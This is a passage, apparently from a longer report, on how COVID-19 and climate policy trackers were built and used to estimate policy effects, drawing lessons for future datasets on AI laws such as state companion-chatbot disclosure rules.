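The studies of deepfake laws had little data. Researchers on Covid-19 and climate change had far more, because nearly every government acted on both, and large teams recorded those actions in a form that suits statistical work. Even so, researchers could say much more about what governments had done than about which measures worked.

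### One row per country per day

The Blavatnik School of Government at the University of Oxford started the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker in early 2020. Hale, Angrist and colleagues describe it in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*. Each case is one jurisdiction on one day, so a country has a row even for days when its government did nothing. By the end of 2020, about 400 volunteers had coded 19 kinds of policy for more than 180 countries, and separately for parts of the United States, Brazil, Britain and Canada.

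Most of the codes are ordinal, meaning that the levels run from mild to strict without any claim that the steps are equal. School closures, for example, run from 0 (no measure) to 3 (all schools closed). For many policies, a flag also records whether the measure covers the whole jurisdiction or only part of it. Each policy then gets a score out of 100:

score = 100 × (level − 0.5 if the policy is only local) / highest level

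Coders record the strictest policy in force anywhere in the country, so a country that closes every school in one city scores 83 out of 100 (2.5 of 3 points), while one that closes only its secondary schools, but nationwide, scores 67 (2 of 3). Hale and colleagues chose this rule partly because strict local measures tend to be where the outbreak is, but they warn that it distorts comparisons between large countries. An AI tracker with the same rule would rate the United States as strict on companion chatbots because of one state's law.

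The tracker's stringency index is the simple average of nine such scores, mostly for lockdown-type measures. A missing entry counts as 0, so the index doesn't distinguish a policy that nobody has coded yet from one that doesn't exist, although the underlying table does.

Volunteers took a short test before they started, attended weekly meetings on hard cases, and saved an archived link to every source. A second coder was supposed to review each entry. Hale and colleagues report that 87% of the data points since June 2020 had needed no revision, but this is not an accuracy rate, because it includes a great many entries that no one had reviewed. Of the 1.2 million points that volunteers entered between June and December, the team had reviewed or changed about 320,000, and it confirmed only 51% of those without editing them. Some edits reflect changes to the codebook, so the error rate is unclear.

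CoronaNet, a rival dataset, has one row per policy instead of one per day. Cheng, Barceló and colleagues (2020) released the first version in April 2020 with over 10,000 hand-coded announcements from more than 190 countries. They held back new records for five days to check them. The dataset has since grown to more than 80,000 records, according to CRAN, the public archive of software for the statistical language R.

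Hale and colleagues compared the two projects' indices and found an average correlation of 0.85 within countries over time, but only 0.275 across countries. The main reason is that CoronaNet's statistical model scores a government relative to what others were doing at the time. For example, the United States closed its primary schools a few weeks before Nigeria did and scored a standard deviation higher. The two datasets would therefore rank governments by strictness very differently, even if the coders had every fact right.

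### The lockdown estimate

Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London made the best-known attempt to estimate effects, studying five kinds of measure in 11 European countries. *The coronavirus response*, a critical account of the modelling, quotes their two main findings, published in *Nature* in 2020, that government measures had averted about 3.1 million deaths by early May and that lockdowns had cut transmission by 81%. The Belgian state cited the work in a court case as evidence that its policies had saved 120,000 lives.

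The Imperial model gave each country a reproduction number, which is how many people each infected person infects. That number could change only when a government introduced a measure. The model calculated the resulting deaths and adjusted the effects of the measures until the calculated deaths matched the recorded ones. Each measure had the same effect in every country, except that the last one introduced in each country had an additional, country-specific effect.

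Critics reran the Imperial team's code and published a reply in *Nature* that focused on Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, where deaths had fallen anyway. The model could fit the Swedish data only by estimating that a ban on public events cut transmission by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% in the other ten countries. When the critics changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, the model attributed the large effect to the new last measure instead. In most of the other countries, the last measure was the lockdown.

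The order of Sweden's measures depended on which date the Imperial team assigned to the ban on gatherings. The team first used 12 March, when the government prohibited gatherings of more than 500 people, and later 29 March, when the limit fell to 50. Either date is defensible, but the choice affected which policy appeared to work.

The estimate of 3.1 million lives saved also assumes that Europeans would have gone on meeting as usual while hospitals filled up, because only government measures could change transmission in the model. Many people would have stayed at home without an order, so governments probably prevented fewer than 3.1 million deaths.

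None of this shows that lockdowns failed, and the critics accepted that the measures together had slowed the virus. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* found that in 15 of 19 European countries with a lockdown, the reproduction number was still significantly above one when the lockdown began, so earlier measures and voluntary caution had not yet stopped the epidemic growing there. In Denmark and Germany, the estimate had already dropped below one, although both had unusual early outbreaks. These figures make it plausible that lockdowns helped, but they can't separate the effect of a lockdown order from the effect of the fear that spread in the same week.

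### Four sound studies out of 36

Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues (2021), in *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, checked how common such problems were. They found 36 peer-reviewed articles, published by late November 2020, whose main purpose was to estimate a Covid-19 policy's effect on cases, deaths or similar outcomes. They rejected nine immediately, eight because they only compared the periods before and after a policy and one because it only compared places at a single time. Three reviewers independently read each of the other 27, then met to agree on a rating.

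| Check | Studies that passed, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| The study shows the outcome over time in a graph | 20 |
| It assumes a suitable and justified growth curve | 5 |
| It allows for the delay before a policy can show results | 19 |
| Nothing else that it failed to account for changed at the same time | 3 |

The reviewers judged four of the 36 studies suitable for estimating a policy's effect, and only one passed all four checks. The checks were lenient, since they did not cover data quality or statistical errors.

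The exact number of studies rated favourably depends on the reviewers. Before they met, their agreement on the overall rating was very poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16, and 45% of their individual ratings were favourable. After the meetings, 4 of the 27 studies (15%) had a favourable rating. In 78% of cases the group settled on the lowest rating that any member had given. Haber and colleagues think discussion reveals more flaws, but the harshest reviewer may also tend to win the argument. The criticism of simultaneous changes is better supported than the count of four, because reviewers made it about nearly every study.

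Hale and colleagues found that most countries moved to a high level of response within the same two weeks of March 2020, usually before their tenth Covid-19 death. As with laws adopted together, these simultaneous changes across the world left researchers little hope of estimating the effect of closing schools alone. Many used a combined index instead, which can at best show that the package of measures had some effect.

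Voluntary behaviour is harder to deal with, because no tracker records it. Hale and colleagues compared their indices with mobile phone data and found that people went out less when policies were stricter. They present this only as an association, since frightening news can lead a government to act and people to stay in on the same day. They also report that the link was stronger for indices that include more policies, but part of that may result from how the indices are calculated. Suppose a lockdown raises eight policies from 0 to 100 and visits to shops fall by 50%. An index that averages nine policies rises by 89 points and one that averages 13 rises by 62, so the same fall in visits works out at 0.56% per point on the narrow index and 0.81% on the broad one.

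Delays between infection and death make it easy to credit the wrong measure. If a disease kills people two to four weeks after infection, deaths on 7 April come from infections between 10 and 24 March. If a country closed schools on 10 March and ordered people to stay at home on 17 March, either measure could have caused a fall in deaths that starts on 7 April.

The check on growth curves, which only five studies passed, matters for anything that spreads. Suppose weekly cases rise from 400 to 800 in a region with a mask rule and from 100 to 200 in a region without one. Cases doubled in both regions, so an estimate that compares growth rates gives zero. A difference-in-differences estimate based on case counts gives (800 − 400) − (200 − 100) = 300, as if the mask rule had caused 300 extra cases. Studies of AI laws will face the same choice between counts and growth rates, because the number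 of people who use chatbots or image generators can also double quickly, and from very different starting points.

More data and more computing did not settle whether stricter government responses to COVID-19 improved outcomes. *Epidemic outcomes following government responses to COVID-19* (Bendavid and Patel, 2024) used daily data on 16 kinds of response in 181 countries for 2020 and 2021 to build 99,736 statistical models, which differed in the choices a reasonable analyst might make. Outcomes improved after stricter measures in 42% of the models. Patel and Bendavid stated their conclusion in the title of an article about this work, *100,000 models show that not much was learned*.

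That conclusion is fair for models of this kind, but the 42% is not evidence that the measures failed. Governments tighten rules when an epidemic is getting worse, so strict rules often come just before bad outcomes. A model that doesn't correct for this can make a useful policy look harmful, and running 58,000 models with the same flaw doesn't remove the bias.

The trackers worked much better as records of what governments did. They showed that governments adopted measures at nearly the same time and in a similar order, whatever the state of their own epidemic. About 80% of countries had relaxed their workplace rules by the end of 2020, and half of those had tightened them again. Haber and colleagues expect better evidence from studies of whole packages of policies and of reopening, when fewer things changed at once. When the Oxford project finished collecting data, the Blavatnik School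 of Government conceded that there was "still much to learn about what works best".

### The same list for every country

Climate researchers had more time and a better outcome to measure. Carbon dioxide emissions come mostly from burning fuel, so statisticians can calculate them in much the same way for every country and every year.

*The Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework* (OECD, 2025) covers 56 policies in 50 countries from 1990 to 2023 and tracks both whether a country has adopted each policy and how stringent it is. The OECD looks for the same policies in every country, so it can record that a country has no carbon tax, whereas its AI database leaves it largely to governments to decide what to enter. Because the climate framework tracks stringency, it can also distinguish a country that raises an existing tax from one that leaves it unchanged.

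A climate policy dataset can show where policymaking is slowing, even without estimating the policies' effects. OECD's *The Climate Action Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that the number and stringency of policies grew by only 1% in 2024. AI trackers can't yet support a comparable finding because they rarely code stringency.

### Looking for the effect first

*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch et al., *Science*, 2024) used the framework's data on about 1,500 policies, including major tightenings of existing ones, in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. The researchers could not test the policies one at a time because every country had several at once, which left no untreated country for comparison. They therefore started from the emissions data.

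1. They divided emissions into four sectors (buildings, electricity, industry and transport) and dealt with developed and developing economies separately.
2. For each sector they built a model that predicts a country's emissions from its income, population, weather and long-term trend.
3. An algorithm then searched for *breaks*, which are lasting drops that the model doesn't predict and that the comparison countries don't share. It could place a break in any country and any year, without knowing when policies had started.
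4. The researchers estimated the size of each break.
5. Only then did they look in the OECD data for policies within a two-year interval around the break.

If a country's transport emissions matched the prediction through 2014 and then ran 20% below it, the algorithm would mark a break in 2015. It found 69 breaks, with an average fall of 19.4%. For 63 of them, the OECD data contained at least one new or tightened policy around the same time. Stechemesser and colleagues call these 63 the successful interventions and estimate that together they cut emissions by 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

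Their main finding is that emissions usually fell more where a measure was part of a mix. In buildings, for example, bans and phase-outs went with a fall of about 32% in combination with other policies and about 13% alone. Taxes were the exception and did about as well or better alone. Of the breaks with a policy nearby, 70% had two or more. Britain's electricity sector had breaks in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price in 2013. Earlier studies attributed the falls mainly to that price, but the OECD data show that Britain was also subsidising renewable power, tightening air pollution standards and announcing the end of coal plants. Stechemesser and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether one policy in a mix caused most of the fall.

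The breaks are probably real, since results were similar with other search algorithms and with synthetic controls, the method used in the study of deepfake websites. The evidence linking them to policies is weaker, because policies are so common that many breaks would have one nearby by chance. About 1,500 policies over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years comes to 0.37 per sector per year in each country. If they fell at random, a two-year window would contain at least one policy 52% of the time, and a window reaching two years either side of the break would contain one 84% of the time. In the study, 63 of the 69 breaks (91%) had a policy nearby.

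With the longer stretch, 65% of the matched breaks would have two or more policies nearby by chance alone, not far below the study's 70%. These figures are rough because real policies tend to come in packages. A better check would be to pick random years for the same countries and sectors and count how many have policies nearby. If the share is close to 91%, the match is weak evidence of what caused the breaks.

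The percentages for mixes also describe only successes, a problem called selection on the outcome. Suppose governments try 100 mixes, of which 10 produce a large fall in emissions, and 20 single policies, of which 4 do. Mixes then make up 10 of the 14 successes, or 71%, although a single policy was twice as likely to succeed. The OECD data do include policies with no break in emissions nearby, so researchers can calculate the success rates a minister would need.

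Some of the advice is fragile because it rests on few cases. Stechemesser and colleagues found no success involving carbon pricing in the electricity sector of developing economies, and OECD's *What works* (2025) repeats that pricing has not consistently worked there, partly because prices were too low. But the published shares imply only three successes in that group. Pricing made up about 13% of the policies adopted, so if each success had come from one policy picked at random, there would be a 66% chance that none of the three involved pricing. Stechemesser and colleagues also warn that they have few cases for developing countries.

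Anthropocene Magazine's *Most climate policies flop* (2024) draws a broader conclusion, treating the policies without a break as failures. But the method can't detect falls smaller than between 4.5% and 13%, depending on the sector and group, so a policy that cut a sector's emissions by 3% would look the same as one that did nothing. A policy that works slowly may also look like part of the country's long-term trend. For the successes, the threshold tends to inflate the estimated effects. If a policy's true effect is 8% and only estimates above 10% count, every estimate that gets through is too high. The average of 19.4% is therefore probably somewhat too high.

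### Five conditions

The two fields suggest five conditions that a dataset should meet before anyone uses it to estimate what policies do.

| Condition | Covid-19, spring 2020 | Climate | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome measured the same way everywhere | Partly: deaths yes, cases depend on testing | Yes: emissions | No: mostly news reports of incidents |
| Frequent observations | Yes: daily | Yearly, over two decades | Frequent reports, but no steady measure of harm |
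| Many adopters at different times | No: nearly all within a fortnight | Yes | For state laws on deepfakes, and few others |
| Coded stringency | Yes: ordinal scales | Yes | Rarely: mostly yes-or-no codes |
| Recorded absence of a policy | Yes: a zero for each day | Yes, for a fixed list of policies | Rarely: no document, no row |

The pandemic datasets met at least three of the five conditions in spring 2020, but governments acted at about the same time, so researchers could not tell which measure worked. Climate data meet all five reasonably well, but researchers still can't separate the effects of individual policies within a mix.

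AI policy meets only the condition on adopters, and only in a few fields, such as deepfakes, on which states have passed laws every year since 2019. The two coding conditions would be the easiest to meet. The study of 20 middle-power jurisdictions already records confirmed absences, and an ordinal scale needs only a codebook and a few weeks of testing. Agreement between governments would help too. The OECD's newer climate database covers 38 of a planned 60 countries and about 1,600 policy instruments. It uses a classification that the participating countries agreed on in 2025, according to a June 2026 report in AFED, an environment magazine. The makers of AI trackers share no classification as detailed.

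The hardest condition to meet is having an outcome measure. No AI harm has a standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, and a general measure of "AI safety" by state or country is unlikely to appear soon. A narrow measure of one duty is more realistic.

### Companion chatbots

State laws on companion chatbots could meet all five conditions within a year or two. California and New York have such laws, Utah has similar rules for mental health chatbots, and lawmakers in other states are working on their own. The laws share a simple requirement that chatbots tell users they are talking to a machine, and anyone can check whether a chatbot complies.

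A research group could open test accounts in all 50 states for the ten most popular companion apps and use software to hold the same short conversation with each one every month. The software would record whether the app discloses that it is an AI at the start, when asked, and after a long gap. That comes to 50 × 10 × 12 = 6,000 conversations a year, which is cheap. The outcome would be measured the same way in every state, without relying on journalists or complaints.

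The policy table would have a row for every state and month. A coder could give 0 to a state with no disclosure duty, 1 if the chatbot must disclose when asked, 2 if it must also disclose at first use, and 3 if it must repeat the notice later. Utah would score 3. States without a law would have zeros from the start, and the group would need to check each one's statutes once to confirm this.

If companies change their apps for the whole country at once, comparing states will show no effect. The monthly record would still show when disclosure jumped, which would be evidence that the law caused it, though weaker evidence than a difference between states. Records of which apps changed, and where, would also show how often a single state's rule spreads, which the current datasets do not show.

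Utah's rules took effect in May 2025 and California's in January 2026, so a group that begins testing now will have no observations from before those laws. It could still collect such observations in states whose duties begin in 2027 or later, provided it starts several months ahead. Checking for on-screen notices would also measure only compliance. To learn whether users became less dependent or were misled less often, researchers would need to survey users in every state with the same questions, also starting before the laws take effect.
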